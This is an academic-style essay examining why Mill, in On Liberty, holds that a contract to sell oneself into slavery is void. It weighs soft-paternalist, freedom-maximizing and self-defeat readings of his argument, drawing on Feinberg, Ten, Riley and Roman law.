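# Mill's argument that liberty does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery

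## Mill's principle of liberty and the case of the slavery contract

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that society may coerce an adult to stop him from harming others, but never for his own good alone. Near the end of the book, Mill considers an agreement by which a man sells himself as a slave. English law at the time treated such an agreement as void, and Mill thinks this was right.

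Mill's claim that liberty does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery looks like an exception to his own principle. The seller is an adult who has agreed to the sale, and he is the one who stands to suffer from it. Readers have long disagreed about whether Mill contradicted himself and, if he didn't, what his reason was. The disagreement has practical consequences because Mill held that his reasons were "of far wider application" than slavery, and how widely they apply depends on what they were.

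### The liberty principle

Mill calls his rule "one very simple principle". In *Paternalism*, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds two claims in it: that preventing harm to others is sometimes a sufficient reason for coercion, and that a person's own good never is. Dworkin assumes that hardly anyone disputes the first claim, apart from extreme pacifists and anarchists. The slavery contract poses a problem for the second.

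The rule, which many writers call the liberty principle, applies to public opinion as well as to law. Mill thought that social pressure could oppress a person more thoroughly than legal penalties, so he rules out using either to punish someone for living foolishly. Others may still reason or plead with him, or avoid his company. The principle protects only adults of sound mind. Mill excludes children and, in a passage that is hard to defend today, whole societies that he thought unable to improve through free discussion.

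The principle protects self-regarding conduct, meaning acts that directly affect only the agent's own interests, or that affect other people only with what Mill calls their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". The word "directly" matters because, as Mill admits, almost anything a man does to himself will eventually affect his relatives or his employer. Mill lets society intervene when the conduct violates a definite duty to others. Society may punish a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to pay his creditors or bring up his children, but it punishes him for failing them, and could do the same if he had put their money into a prudent investment. Similarly, a policeman may be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished simply for being drunk. Society must tolerate vaguer harms, such as a bad example or a citizen being less useful than he might have been, for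 the sake of freedom.

Agreements can also be self-regarding. Mill argues that if each adult is free in his own concerns, then several adults are free to settle by agreement whatever concerns only them.

Mill bases his principle of liberty on utility, meaning the effect of an action or a rule on human well-being, and expressly gives up any support from the idea of a natural right independent of utility. He understands well-being broadly, as the lasting interests of "man as a progressive being". In the chapter on individuality, he calls the free development of one's own character one of the "leading essentials of well-being" and complains that most people see no worth in it for its own sake. He therefore can't defend the slavery contract by saying that a man owns himself and may sell himself, or reject it by saying that freedom is sacred and not for sale, because any reason he gives must in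 the end be about how people's lives go.

Mill judges rules by their effect on well-being, yet he refuses ever to coerce a person for that person's own good. He argues that a man has more interest in his own life going well than anyone else has, except where there are strong personal attachments, and that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. Society has to act on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case. Mill puts most weight on the argument that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place, because people tend to mistake their own tastes for morality. Adults left alone will make mistakes, but Mill thinks those mistakes do far less damage than letting others force on a man what they take to be his good.

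Dworkin sets out the argument in steps. Restraint is an evil, so whoever proposes it bears the burden of proof. Protecting others cannot justify restraining self-regarding conduct, which leaves only the person's own good as a justification. But compulsion either fails to advance that good or causes evils that outweigh the gain. Therefore a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel him.

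Mill's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that compulsion always fails or does more harm than good, and his fellow utilitarians attacked that claim early. James Fitzjames Stephen objected that Mill had not proved that most adults know and pursue their interests so well that no compulsion could help them. A century later the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a sympathetic reader, thought Mill had credited the average person with the psychology of a middle-aged man whose desires have settled. Dworkin agrees that the claim can't support an absolute ban on compulsion. Some compulsion surely does more good than harm, he argues, and stopping a man from selling himself into slavery might be an example. An argument from consequences gives at most a strong presumption against interfering.

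Mill still writes in absolute terms, so Dworkin concludes that a second argument runs through the book. On this argument, choosing for oneself is good whatever one chooses, and coercing an adult for his own benefit denies that he is an independent agent. If Dworkin is right, Mill has two reasons for leaving people alone, and they may lead to different conclusions about a man who chooses to give up making his own choices.

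### Paternalism and the unsafe bridge

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, without his consent, for his own good. Dworkin's examples include laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets, laws that force people to save for retirement, and bans on duelling. He also includes rules that carry no penalty but make a plan difficult or impossible to carry out, such as the rule that no man can make a valid contract for perpetual servitude, an example he credits to Mill. This rule also restricts the would-be master, who loses a claim he could otherwise have taken to court. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when it has to restrict people other than those it protects, and suspects it may need a stronger justification.

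Philosophers now distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism limits interference for a person's own good to choices that are too ill-informed or not voluntary enough to count as his. Hard paternalism also allows overriding choices that he understood and intended.

In the fifth chapter of On Liberty, Mill describes an official who sees a man about to cross a bridge that the official knows is unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill says the official may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants, and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The man had decided only to get to the other side, so the official has not overruled a decision to risk the bridge collapsing.

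If the bridge is dangerous but the man is not certain to fall, Mill argues that only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. The official may warn him but must then let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Mill applies the same reasoning to poisons. The state may require a label that tells the buyer what he has bought, since no buyer can want not to know. It should not require a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would sometimes keep the drug from people with a legitimate use for it and would always cost them money.

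Stopping a man from crossing a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe is soft paternalism, if it is paternalism at all. Mill rules out hard paternalism, which would include stopping the man if he had heard the warning and still wanted to cross.

### Self-sale in law

A slavery contract is an agreement by which an adult sells himself, or lets someone else sell him, into slavery. People made such contracts for a very long time, and lawmakers had to decide what to do about them.

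The debtor's self-sale is the oldest form on record. The Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian collection of laws from the eighteenth century BC, deals with a man who cannot meet a debt and sells himself, his wife or his children. In L. W. King's translation they work for three years in the buyer's house and go free in the fourth. (Whether this was a bargain or simply the penalty for default is open to argument.)

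Roman law had no such time limit. *The Institutes of Justinian*, the emperor's sixth-century textbook for law students (trans. J. B. Moyle, 5th ed., 1913), says that some people are born slaves and others become slaves through capture in war. The only other route it gives is for a free man over twenty to "collusively" let another person sell him in order to share in the price. It also describes slavery as contrary to nature.

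The word "collusively" is there because Roman jurists classed the transaction as a fraud. *Self-sale and Voluntary Entry into Unfreedom, 300–1100* (Rio 2012) explains that a free man officially had no price and could not sell himself, so the jurists asked who had deceived whom. The man could reclaim his freedom if he had not known that he was free, if he was under twenty, or if the buyer had also known that he was free and so had shared in the fraud. In practice the test was whether he had taken a share of the price. Slaves never received one, so a man who did must have known that he was free. His punishment was to remain a slave. Rio observes that this gave the parties exactly the arrangement they had made and protected the buyer.

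Roman emperors sometimes cancelled self-sales on appeal. In the third century, Valerian and Gallienus annulled a document that a man had signed under duress declaring himself a slave. They added that it would have been invalid even without the duress, because nobody becomes a slave by private agreement. Rio doubts that such rulings were meant to defend liberty, since they often struck down informal grants of freedom as well. She thinks the emperors mainly wanted changes of status to go through public channels, perhaps because a person's status affected his taxes.

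According to Rio, Leo VI of Byzantium, in the late ninth century, was the only emperor who seriously tried to stop people from selling themselves into slavery. He held that a man who wishes to sell himself has lost his reason. His law required that both buyer and seller be flogged and that the seller stay free. Rio suspects that it had little success, since Leo himself remarked on how common the practice was.

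It is hard to say how common self-sale was elsewhere, or how voluntary. The ancient evidence comes mainly from laws, and historians have tended to assume that force or hunger lay behind every case. Hunger certainly lay behind some. Gregory of Tours reports that poor people sold themselves in the famine of 585, though Rio warns that writers of the period used such scenes to dramatise bad government. But some people who gave up their freedom were neither starving nor insane. The Roman jurist Ulpian mentions free men who let themselves be sold to become a master's business manager, and in the eleventh century the French monastery of Marmoutier recorded sixty-five cases of people giving themselves to it. Some of these people were skilled workers or administrators. According to work by Dominique Barthélemy that Rio reports, unfreedom was a kind of career for them, and they bargained hard over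 the terms. Historians disagree about whether to call the result slavery or serfdom.

Mill briefly reports that in the England of his time, and in most other civilised countries, an engagement to become a slave would be void, and neither the courts nor public opinion would hold a man to it. He cites no statute or case, and writes as if his readers will not ask for one. A void contract is one that the law will not enforce. Leo went much further by making the sale a crime. Under the rule Mill describes, a man could serve his purchaser for as long as he pleased, but no court would send him back if he left.

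### The puzzle

A man of full age and sound mind, with no debts or dependants, might agree to sell himself into slavery to a willing buyer. By the tests of *On Liberty*, their agreement seems to be self-regarding, because it binds only the two of them and both consent. Society should then try to talk the man out of it and otherwise leave him alone. Yet Mill approves of a rule that defeats the man's plan, and Dworkin calls this the one exception to Mill's ban on paternalism.

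Mill openly describes the rule against slavery contracts as a limit on a man's power to dispose of his own life, and sets out to justify it. He does not use three easier arguments. The first is that a man who sells himself deserts his family or his creditors. This would cover only some sellers, and Mill treats engagements that violate the rights of third parties as a separate exception, introducing the slavery contract as one that injures the person who makes it. The second is that a sale is trade, which he says elsewhere in the chapter is a social act that society may regulate. He discusses the contract under private agreements instead. The third is that a court does not interfere with anyone when it declines to enforce a bargain.

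There are three competing readings of that justification. On the soft-paternalist reading, the contract is void because nobody can trust that the seller's consent is informed and voluntary. On the freedom-maximizing reading, it is void because the seller will have more freedom over the rest of his life if the law refuses the contract than if it enforces it. On the self-defeat reading, a right grounded in freedom cannot include a right to give that freedom up.

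## Reconstructing the argument and setting the tests for a reading

Mill makes his whole case in about ten sentences of the fifth chapter, in the middle of a long paragraph on private agreements. People who want to do something together don't need a contract as long as they all still want to do it. But people change their minds, so they often have to bind themselves, and Mill thinks that "as a general rule" they should keep these engagements. The slavery contract is his example of an exception, where the law releases a person because the agreement is "injurious" to him.

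### The passage, sentence by sentence

Mill begins by reporting that a contract to become a slave would be "null and void; neither enforced by law nor by opinion". He thinks it "apparent" why the law should limit a man's "power of voluntarily disposing of his own lot". But Ten (1980), whose *Mill on Liberty* is a generally sympathetic study, calls the argument unclear.

Mill then goes back to society's reason for leaving a person alone, which he says is "consideration for his liberty". In the next sentence he says that a man's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is "desirable, or at the least endurable, to him", and that his good is usually best served by letting him pursue it in his own way. Mill doesn't say how the two sentences are related. Perhaps liberty matters because free people tend to get what suits them, or perhaps it matters even when they don't. Dworkin found both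 ideas throughout the book.

Mill's objection to the sale begins at the word "But". By selling himself, the man "abdicates his liberty" and "foregoes any future use of it, beyond that single act". Mill concludes that he "defeats, in his own case, the very purpose" that justified letting him dispose of himself. That purpose could be his liberty or his good, since Mill has just mentioned both. The two can differ, because a well-treated slave has lost his liberty but his life may be going tolerably well.

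Mill next says that the man's position after the sale has "no longer the presumption in its favour" that it would have if he stayed in it voluntarily. If a hired labourer is free to quit but keeps coming to work, that is some evidence that he can bear the job, whereas a slave may keep working only because he has no way of leaving. The slave's signature was also evidence, but only of how slavery looked to him when he signed.

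Mill completes his case by saying that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free", and that it "is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom."

The argument can be set out in nine steps:

1. Society leaves a person's self-regarding choices alone out of consideration for his liberty.
2. What a person chooses voluntarily probably suits him, or is at least bearable to him, and he usually does best by pursuing his good in his own way.
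3. A man who sells himself as a slave uses his liberty once and gives up all later use of it.
4. So the sale defeats, in his case, the purpose for which society left him free to dispose of himself (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. Because he can no longer leave, his staying is no evidence that slavery suits him (from 2 and 3).
6. The principle of freedom cannot require that a person be free to give up his freedom.
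7. So the usual reasons for leaving a person's choices alone do not protect the slavery contract (from 4, 5 and 6).
8. The contract injures the man it binds, and such an injury can be reason enough to release him.
9. So law and opinion may treat the contract as void (from 7 and 8).

Mill never explicitly states step 7. Step 8 comes from the sentence just before the slavery example, where he reports that people "sometimes" consider such an injury a sufficient reason. He doesn't argue for it there, but without it the argument would stop at step 7.

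### Three strands and three readings

The nine steps contain three strands of argument. The first, about evidence, is that a choice is a sign of what suits the chooser, whereas the slave's staying in slavery is not (steps 2 and 5). The second, about purpose, is that the sale defeats the point of leaving the man free (steps 1, 3 and 4). The third is about what a principle of freedom could possibly require (step 6).

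The soft-paternalist reading relies on the strand about evidence. If society defers to voluntary choices because they are good evidence of what suits people, it has less reason to defer where the evidence is poor. Riley (1998) takes the point further in *Mill on Liberty*, which shares its title with Ten's book. Since nobody can tell from the slave's later conduct whether slavery is tolerable to him, nobody can presume that it helps him develop as a person either. But step 5 is about the years after the sale, while the soft-paternalist reading is about whether to trust the seller's consent on the day. Defenders of the reading have to connect the two, perhaps by using Mill's remarks on irrevocable decisions in his *Principles of Political Economy*.

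The freedom-maximizing reading relies on step 4 and takes the purpose to be the man's freedom over his whole life. Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, quotes Dworkin as saying that the main consideration is "to preserve the liberty of the person to make future choices". If the purpose is instead his good, step 4 supports a slightly different argument, that refusing the contract leaves him better off.

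On the self-defeat reading, the argument rests mainly on step 6, with some support from step 4. Lovett (2009), in *Mill on Consensual Domination*, describes the sale as "a sort of performative contradiction", because the seller's act undermines the principle that would otherwise make it legitimate. Lovett sees the appeal of this reading, though he doesn't think it succeeds. It seems to show what is wrong with the contract without second-guessing anyone's view of his own interests or predicting how the slave's life will go.

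Mill doesn't separate the strands, and he may have thought of them as a single argument. Anyone who says that one of them is the real argument should be able to explain why he included the others.

### What "cannot require" leaves open

The claim that a principle cannot require something is weaker than the claim that the principle forbids it. The rules of chess never require a player to castle, but they allow it. Taken literally, step 6 means that a society can refuse to uphold slavery contracts without violating the liberty principle. It doesn't follow that upholding them would violate the principle.

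Mill may have chosen the verb deliberately, since he is willing to say when he thinks the principle demands something. A few lines later, he says that the same principle "requires" that people who have bound themselves to one another should be able to release one another by agreement.

Mill's other short sentence, that it is not freedom to be allowed to alienate one's freedom, sounds stronger, but it shows at most that the law takes no freedom away by refusing to let people sell themselves. The part of his argument about evidence is similarly limited, because if the slave's staying is no evidence that slavery suits him, it is also no evidence that slavery makes him miserable.

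The strand about purpose comes closest to giving society a reason to act, since anyone who cares about a man's liberty or his good has some reason to stop him from defeating it. But, as with step 8, Mill's ban on paternalism rules such reasons out.

Riley argues that a society committed to Mill's principle must refuse these contracts, and he doesn't rest the conclusion on the seller's own good. A buyer can't know whether the seller will always be content as a slave or will one day want to leave. If society recognises the contract, it commits itself to holding the seller even if he later wants to leave. Riley thinks that no law could recognise slavery contracts and still tell willing slaves from unwilling ones, so society must either enforce the contracts permanently or never enforce them. A society that values individuality must never enforce them.

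A master would go to court only if his slave had run away or refused to obey. In practice, then, the law would enforce a slavery contract only against people who wanted to get out of it.

But that is also true of ordinary contracts, since nobody sues a builder who is doing the work. To distinguish the slave from the reluctant builder, Riley has to rely on his further claim that the slave has sold "his very person", including his liberty to act on his own judgment. Whether that difference is enough depends on what makes slavery worse than other engagements.

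### Void, but not a crime

Mill says the contract is void, but not that anyone should be punished for making it. Leo VI had provided for such a punishment, but none of the nine steps supports one.

Even so, the master loses a good deal when the contract is void. Pérez Salazar explains in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism* that a valid contract would entitle the master to have the public authorities capture a runaway and bring him back by force. If the master himself used force to hold a man under a void contract, he would be harming another person, which Mill's principle already allows society to prevent. Mill doesn't say whether the buyer should get his money back.

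Mill drew the same line elsewhere. Pérez Salazar quotes a passage from the *Principles*, first published in 1848, where Mill puts the slavery contract among engagements that "the law refuses to enforce". His reasons there concern either the interest of the person who promised or "the general policy of the state". In an 1871 letter on coolie labour, he treats the invalidity of a contract and a penalty for making it as separate measures, so he clearly knew what criminal penalties would add. Anyone who cites the slavery passage to support a criminal ban therefore claims more than Mill says in it.

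### Is refusing to enforce a contract interference?

If nobody is punished, one could argue that Mill has no exception to explain. The liberty principle restricts coercion, and although enforcing a slavery contract would require coercion, a court that refuses to enforce it coerces no one. The two men can still live as master and slave for as long as they both like.

People may also have their own reasons for refusing to help. Course notes from Pomona College, for a class on Dworkin's essay, suggest that the members of a society might not want to take part in enforcing wicked contracts. They would be refusing in order to avoid doing wrong themselves, and that reason would hold even if paternalism were always wrong.

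But Mill says that the rule limits the man's "power" of disposing of his life. This is the power to bind himself so that someone else can rely on him, and he might badly want it. Suppose he needs a large sum for his brother's medical treatment and has nothing to sell but himself. The law lets him serve anyone he likes but, as Riley points out, no reasonable buyer will pay for a slave who is free to leave. Riley concludes that non-enforcement "has the practical effect of a prohibition". The man can still work as a servant, but he can't raise the money by selling himself.

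Elsewhere in the chapter Mill counts effects of this sort as interference. He says that taxing drink merely to make it harder to get differs "only in degree" from banning it, and that a higher price is a prohibition for those who can't pay it, though he accepts such taxes when the state needs the revenue. A tax is more coercive than a court's refusal to act. But if making gin too expensive for a poor man interferes with his liberty, it is hard to see how removing every buyer for a man who wants to sell himself could fail to interfere with his.

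Mill's argument also counts against the reply that refusing to enforce the sale is not interference. If that were so, he would not need to explain, as he does, why "the reason for not interfering" does not protect the sale.

The reply would also justify conduct that Mill could hardly have accepted. A legislature that disliked a religious sect could refuse to enforce the sect's leases and printing contracts, then claim that it had not restricted anyone's liberty.

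Ten has a better version, which doesn't depend on denying that there is interference. He imagines a man who has sold himself and, after a few years, detests his life as a slave, is losing his health to the work, and refuses to obey any longer. If the slave-holder can invoke the contract, the law will use its sanctions to help one man harm another who no longer consents. This case falls between harm with consent, where the consent normally still stands at the time of the harm, and a clear case of harm to others, where the victim never consented. Ten suggests that Mill may have counted it as harm to others, in which case refusing to enforce the contract isn't paternalism.

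The same could be said of anyone who regrets a contract and is made to keep it. Ten answers that harm to others only makes interference permissible in principle, and society must still weigh the advantages against the disadvantages. He thinks the harm of perpetual slavery is grave enough to settle the matter. This position is reasonable, but Ten offers it on Mill's behalf, and it fits imperfectly with step 8, where the injury is to the seller himself.

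The reply is still right that voiding a contract is milder than punishing the people who made it, and that it leaves willing parties alone. This narrows Mill's exception, but he still has to justify it.

### Tests for a reading

Five tests will help to decide between the three readings.

1. It should fit the words. Mill calls the sale a voluntary act and says that the law limits the seller's power. He also says that the slave's position has lost a presumption in its favour, and that the principle "cannot require" the freedom to make the sale. A reading is weaker if it has to ignore any of these remarks or explain it away.

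2. It should be consistent with the ban on paternalism. Young (2009), in *John Stuart Mill, Ronald Dworkin, and Paternalism*, reviews several attempts to clear Mill of contradiction. Some of Mill's supporters treat the absolute ban as rhetoric that was never meant to cover extreme cases, but Young finds too many passages in the book that say the same thing. A reading that appeals to the seller's own good has to explain why the same reasoning would not let an official hold back a man who has heard the warning about a dangerous bridge and wants to cross it anyway.

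3. It should fit Mill's other writings. The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks Mill should have kept the ban and dropped his paternalistic objection to slavery contracts, since there may be other grounds for outlawing them. Young replies that Mill repeated the objection unchanged over three decades, so he is unlikely to have mistaken his own reasons. The *Principles* and the letter on coolie labour are evidence of what those reasons were.

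4. It should explain why the reasons are "of far wider application". Mill limits them by "the necessities of life", which constantly require people to accept restrictions on their freedom, though not to resign it. He also says that, apart from agreements about money or money's worth, there are perhaps none from which a person should have no liberty at all to withdraw, and he goes on to discuss Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that personal engagements should bind only for a limited time. A reading that covers only slavery is therefore too narrow. A good one should also say where restricting one's freedom ends and resigning it begins.

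5. It should not prove too much. Sneddon describes how Richard Doerflinger, an opponent of assisted suicide, uses the ban on self-sale to argue that respect for freedom forbids helping people to die, because death ends freedom altogether. Yet Mill lets an informed man risk his life on the bridge. Lovett points out that a job or a car loan also reduces a person's freedom, and that having children reduces it considerably and for good. Marriage is a particularly useful check. Ten notes that Mill thought Mormon polygamy violated the principle of liberty and still opposed suppressing it, because the women had entered it voluntarily. Enlistment is a harder case, since a recruit who signs on for ten years gives up a great deal of freedom and can't simply leave when he changes his mind. If a reading makes his enlistment void as well, its defenders will need more support than the slavery passage gives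 them, because Mill doesn't mention soldiers there.

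## Reading one: the seller's consent cannot be trusted

On the soft-paternalist reading, Mill objects to the slavery contract because the seller doesn't properly understand what he is agreeing to. The seller is like Mill's traveller at the unsafe bridge, and the law may refuse the sale because he probably doesn't want the life he is signing up for. If this reading is right, Mill makes no exception to his ban on paternalism.

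Mill doesn't question the seller's consent in the slavery passage, so defenders of this reading have to turn to his economics textbook to explain why the seller's signature isn't good evidence that slavery will suit him.

### What the *Principles* adds

In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill argues that governments should generally leave economic life alone, with some exceptions. In Book V, chapter XI, he considers contracts by which a person binds himself. He accepts, as a general rule, that governments should leave these alone because most people take a "juster and more intelligent view of their own interest" than a legislature or an official could take for them. His first exception covers people who can't judge for themselves, such as young children and the insane. Supporters of the Factory Acts wanted to add women to this group, but Mill objects that women are as capable as men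 of managing their own affairs.

The second exception, in section 10, applies when a person "attempts to decide irrevocably now" what will be best for him at some distant time. Mill says we may presume that someone judges his own interest well only if he judges from actual experience, especially present experience. We may not presume it if he decides before having any experience and can't reverse the decision after experience shows it was wrong.

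Mill then turns to people who have contracted to keep doing something for ever, or for a long time, with no power to revoke the agreement. Their keeping to it is no evidence that it suits them, since they have no choice. Mill calls the presumption from their original consent "next to null", since they may have been young and had no "real knowledge of what they undertook".

The point about keeping to the agreement is almost the same as the sentence in *On Liberty* about the slave's position losing the presumption in its favour. The point about consent doesn't appear there, and it is the one that the soft-paternalist reading needs. With it added, the argument runs as follows:

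1. Society leaves a man's choices about his own interests alone because it presumes that he is the best judge of them.
2. That presumption is sound only if he judges from experience and can change his mind when experience proves him wrong.
3. A man who sells himself decides how he will spend the rest of his life before he has spent any of it as a slave, and he can't change his mind.
4. So his signature is almost no evidence that slavery will suit him.
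5. His staying is no evidence either, because he can't leave.
6. So society has no reason to presume that the contract is good for him, and the law may refuse to enforce it.

Mill's example in section 10 is marriage, and he doesn't mention slavery there. But the description fits slavery at least as well, since most people who marry have seen many marriages, while few Englishmen of Mill's time had lived among slaves.

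The six steps don't yet amount to a soft paternalist argument. They show that the seller is a poor judge of his future interests, but a poor judge can still choose freely. A soft paternalist has to add that someone who doesn't know what slavery is like hasn't really chosen it, just as the traveller hasn't chosen to fall. The comparison is rather loose, because the traveller wrongly thinks the bridge is sound and a warning would correct him. The seller already knows that he will be a slave. He doesn't know how he will feel about it in ten years, and no warning can tell him that. People who choose to have a first child don't know how they will feel about it later either, yet the choice is still their own.

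Only one of Mill's two complaints about irrevocable decisions, that the seller decides before he has any experience, concerns the quality of his consent. The other, that he can't change his mind afterwards, would apply even to a man who knew exactly what he was getting. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains that a soft paternalist looks only at the quality of the choice when the person makes it. Suppose young adults take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret having started. Their choice may still be voluntary enough, and their later regret doesn't make it less so. Similarly, a debt isn't void just because the borrower will one day think it was unwise. On this view, the slave's misery is a reason to void the contract only if it shows that he didn't understand what he was signing.

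The two complaints can be connected. A man should know far more before taking a job he can never quit than before taking one he can quit next week. Irrevocability would then matter because it raises the standard that consent has to meet.

### Feinberg's presumption

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made the fullest soft-paternalist case against slavery contracts in *Legal Paternalism* (1971; reprinted in Carlos Nino's *Rights*, 1992). For Feinberg, a choice is fully voluntary when a person makes it calmly and deliberately, knows the relevant facts, and acts without coercive pressure, compulsion or clouded judgement. Most harmful choices fall somewhere between this and complete involuntariness. Feinberg compares this demanding standard to what Aristotle called deliberate choice, a narrower category than Aristotle's "voluntary" acts, which included those of infants and of men in a rage.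 Feinberg sets the standard high because acts that meet it express a person's "settled values and preferences".

Since officials can't see directly whether a choice meets the standard, they have to start from presumptions. Feinberg imagines a policeman who finds John Doe about to chop off his own hand. The policeman may stop him by force, because hardly anyone in his right mind would do such a thing. But Doe must have a chance to rebut the presumption. A tribunal has to let him carry on if the evidence persuades it that he is calm, competent and under no pressure. It judges only whether the decision is really Doe's, not whether it is wise, and it should demand stronger evidence when the presumption is stronger.

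Feinberg thinks there is a very strong presumption that anyone who offers to sell himself is incompetent, unfree or misinformed. Before validating the contract, the state should therefore insist on psychiatric testimony, waiting periods, public witnesses and other safeguards, much as it takes precautions over marriages and wills. He expects that very few contracts, and perhaps none, would survive. But he insists that the state would have to judge each case separately, using tests of mental illness that don't count the wish to be a slave as proof of illness. That rules out Leo VI's view that a man who wants to sell himself has lost his reason. It also rules out a modern version of that view, the political theorist Raphael Cohen-Almagor's suggestion, cited by Szerletics in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, that a person who decides to become a slave is "not rational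 enough" to be fully responsible for his future.

So far Feinberg's argument supports strict regulation of slavery contracts, whereas the law Mill describes makes them all void. To justify voiding them all, Feinberg adds two practical points. Testing consent would be cumbersome and expensive, and taxpayers, who have no choice about paying, would bear the cost. Even expensive tests might be so unreliable that some mentally ill people would end up as slaves. The state might therefore do better to presume in every case, with no chance of rebuttal, that the seller's consent is not voluntary. Some rational people would lose a bargain they wanted, but Feinberg thinks it better for the state to refuse, say, a hundred people wrongly than to approve one wrongly.

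The point about expense doesn't prove much, because a buyer who can pay a million dollars for a slave can also pay for the psychiatrist. The point about unreliable tests is better, and some made-up figures show how strong it can be.

### A screening test with numbers

Suppose that 1,000 people offer to sell themselves, and that 50 of the offers are fully voluntary. A panel examines everyone. It approves 95% of the voluntary offers and, by mistake, 10% of the others. On average the results would be:

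| | Fully voluntary | Not fully voluntary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 47.5 | 95 | 142.5 |
| Refused | 2.5 | 855 | 857.5 |

Of the 142.5 contracts the panel approves, 95, or two in three, bind someone who did not truly choose to be a slave. The panel correctly judges at least nine in ten sellers of each kind, but sellers with defective consent are so numerous that a tenth of them outnumber all the sellers with sound consent.

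If the state refused every contract, it would disappoint the 47.5 voluntary sellers whom the panel would have approved, but save the 95 whose defective offers the panel would also have approved. So refusing everyone is better even if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. At Feinberg's rate of a hundred to one, the panel would be better than refusing everyone only if it approved fewer than one in 2,000 of the defective offers.

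These results depend heavily on the assumption that voluntary sellers are rare. If half of the 1,000 offers were voluntary, the panel would approve 475 people rightly and 50 wrongly, so only about one approved contract in ten would bind someone who hadn't chosen it. If both kinds of mistake counted equally, the panel would do far better than a blanket refusal. But if a wrongful approval counted as a hundred times worse than a wrongful refusal, blanket refusal would still be much better. The weight given to each kind of mistake can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the test.

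Giving wrongful approvals more weight than wrongful refusals has some justification. A seller whom the panel wrongly refuses loses the price but can still work for the buyer for as long as he likes, whereas one whom it wrongly approves may spend the rest of his life in a condition he never chose. That is a harm by his own values, since by assumption he didn't want slavery. A ratio of a hundred to one may still be too high, especially if the man the panel refuses needed the money to save his brother's life.

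In *Immutable Contract Rules, the Bargaining Process, and Inalienable Rights*, Hudson argues that this form of paternalism justifies only procedural limits on contracts, not bans on particular terms. For slavery, that would mean improving the panel. Given the figures, Hudson seems right about many contracts but perhaps not about this one, because no likely improvement would be enough if sound consent is rare and a mistaken approval enslaves someone for life.

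### The informed and settled seller

The hardest case for the soft-paternalist reading is a seller who understands what he is agreeing to. Suppose a free steward has run the same household for ten years and knows how the master treats his slaves. He has thought about selling himself for a long time and taken advice, and he wants to give the price to a cause he cares about. Feinberg mentions this motive among others, such as a religious conviction that calls for a life of penitence, or payment for some supreme pleasure already enjoyed, as in the Faust legend. The steward also has historical parallels. The free Romans who let themselves be sold to become business managers, and the craftsmen who bargained over their terms with the monks of Marmoutier, seem to have had a fair idea of what they were getting.

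A soft paternalist has no obvious complaint against the steward's consent, yet the rule that Mill defends would make his contract void too.

Feinberg concludes that Mill became a hard paternalist at this point, believing slavery so great an evil that nobody should be allowed to choose it, however voluntarily. He points to Mill's remarks that a voluntary choice is "evidence" of what suits a person, and that a person's good is "on the whole" best served by leaving him to pursue it. Mill seems to be weighing harms here. On this view, coercion usually does a person more harm than good, but the balance is reversed when he chooses slavery. Feinberg offers his own argument about unreliable tests, which is the best soft-paternalist argument against slavery contracts, as something Mill could have said instead.

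Mill extends his reasons from slavery to lesser engagements, whereas Feinberg starts with the lesser ones. Employees agree to do more or less what their boss tells them during working hours. Courts will enforce a shop seller's promise not to open another next door, and in one leading case the seller of an arms business, which had fetched £287,000, had to stay out of the trade worldwide for twenty-five years. If people may sell that much of their liberty, Feinberg argues, slavery is only the extreme case of something permissible. He rules it out because of practical difficulties, such as the expense of finding out whether people mean it.

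The usual reply about the steward is that law has to work by general rules. No court can reliably tell him from the confused and desperate people who would make the same offer, so it has to treat them all alike. This reply is better than it may seem, because a law that voids his contract to protect the others isn't overruling him for his own good, and so strictly speaking isn't paternalistic towards him.

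But Mill was suspicious of general rules of this kind. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate to buy poison, even though the requirement would presumably have saved a few lives. A defender of the reading could answer that most people who buy poison have an ordinary reason and the rest can learn the danger from a label, whereas few sellers are like the steward and the others can't learn from a label what slavery is like. This answer is plausible, but it makes Mill's argument depend on how many sellers are confused, and he never says that most are.

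Several other philosophers have discussed whether Mill contradicted himself, including John D. Hodson in the article *Mill, Paternalism, and Slavery* (1981) and John Kleinig in the book *Paternalism* (1983). In *More on Self-Enslavement and Paternalism in Mill*, a 1989 note in *Utilitas*, Brown discussed both works, cited the passage on irrevocable decisions from the *Principles*, and defended Mill as consistent. After *Utilitas* accepted the note, Brown found that Vinit Haksar had already made a similar defence in *Equality, Liberty and Perfectionism* (1979).

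One can use the *Principles* to defend Mill's consistency without accepting the soft-paternalist reading, though. Mill may have thought that his reasons for deferring to people's choices never applied to irreversible decisions, whoever made them and however carefully. That would explain the steward's case without finding any fault in his consent. But the ban on paternalism would then be narrower than Mill's absolute wording suggests.

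### How hard paternalism gets back in

A soft paternalist might instead deny that the steward's consent is good enough. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg asks whether a choice is voluntary enough, no longer whether it is fully voluntary. As Arneson explains, the level required rises with the size of the possible harm and the difficulty of undoing it. Slavery for life is a very large harm and, if the law enforces it, an irreversible one. The standard could therefore be so high that the steward fails it, perhaps because he is fond of the household or has been low since his wife died.

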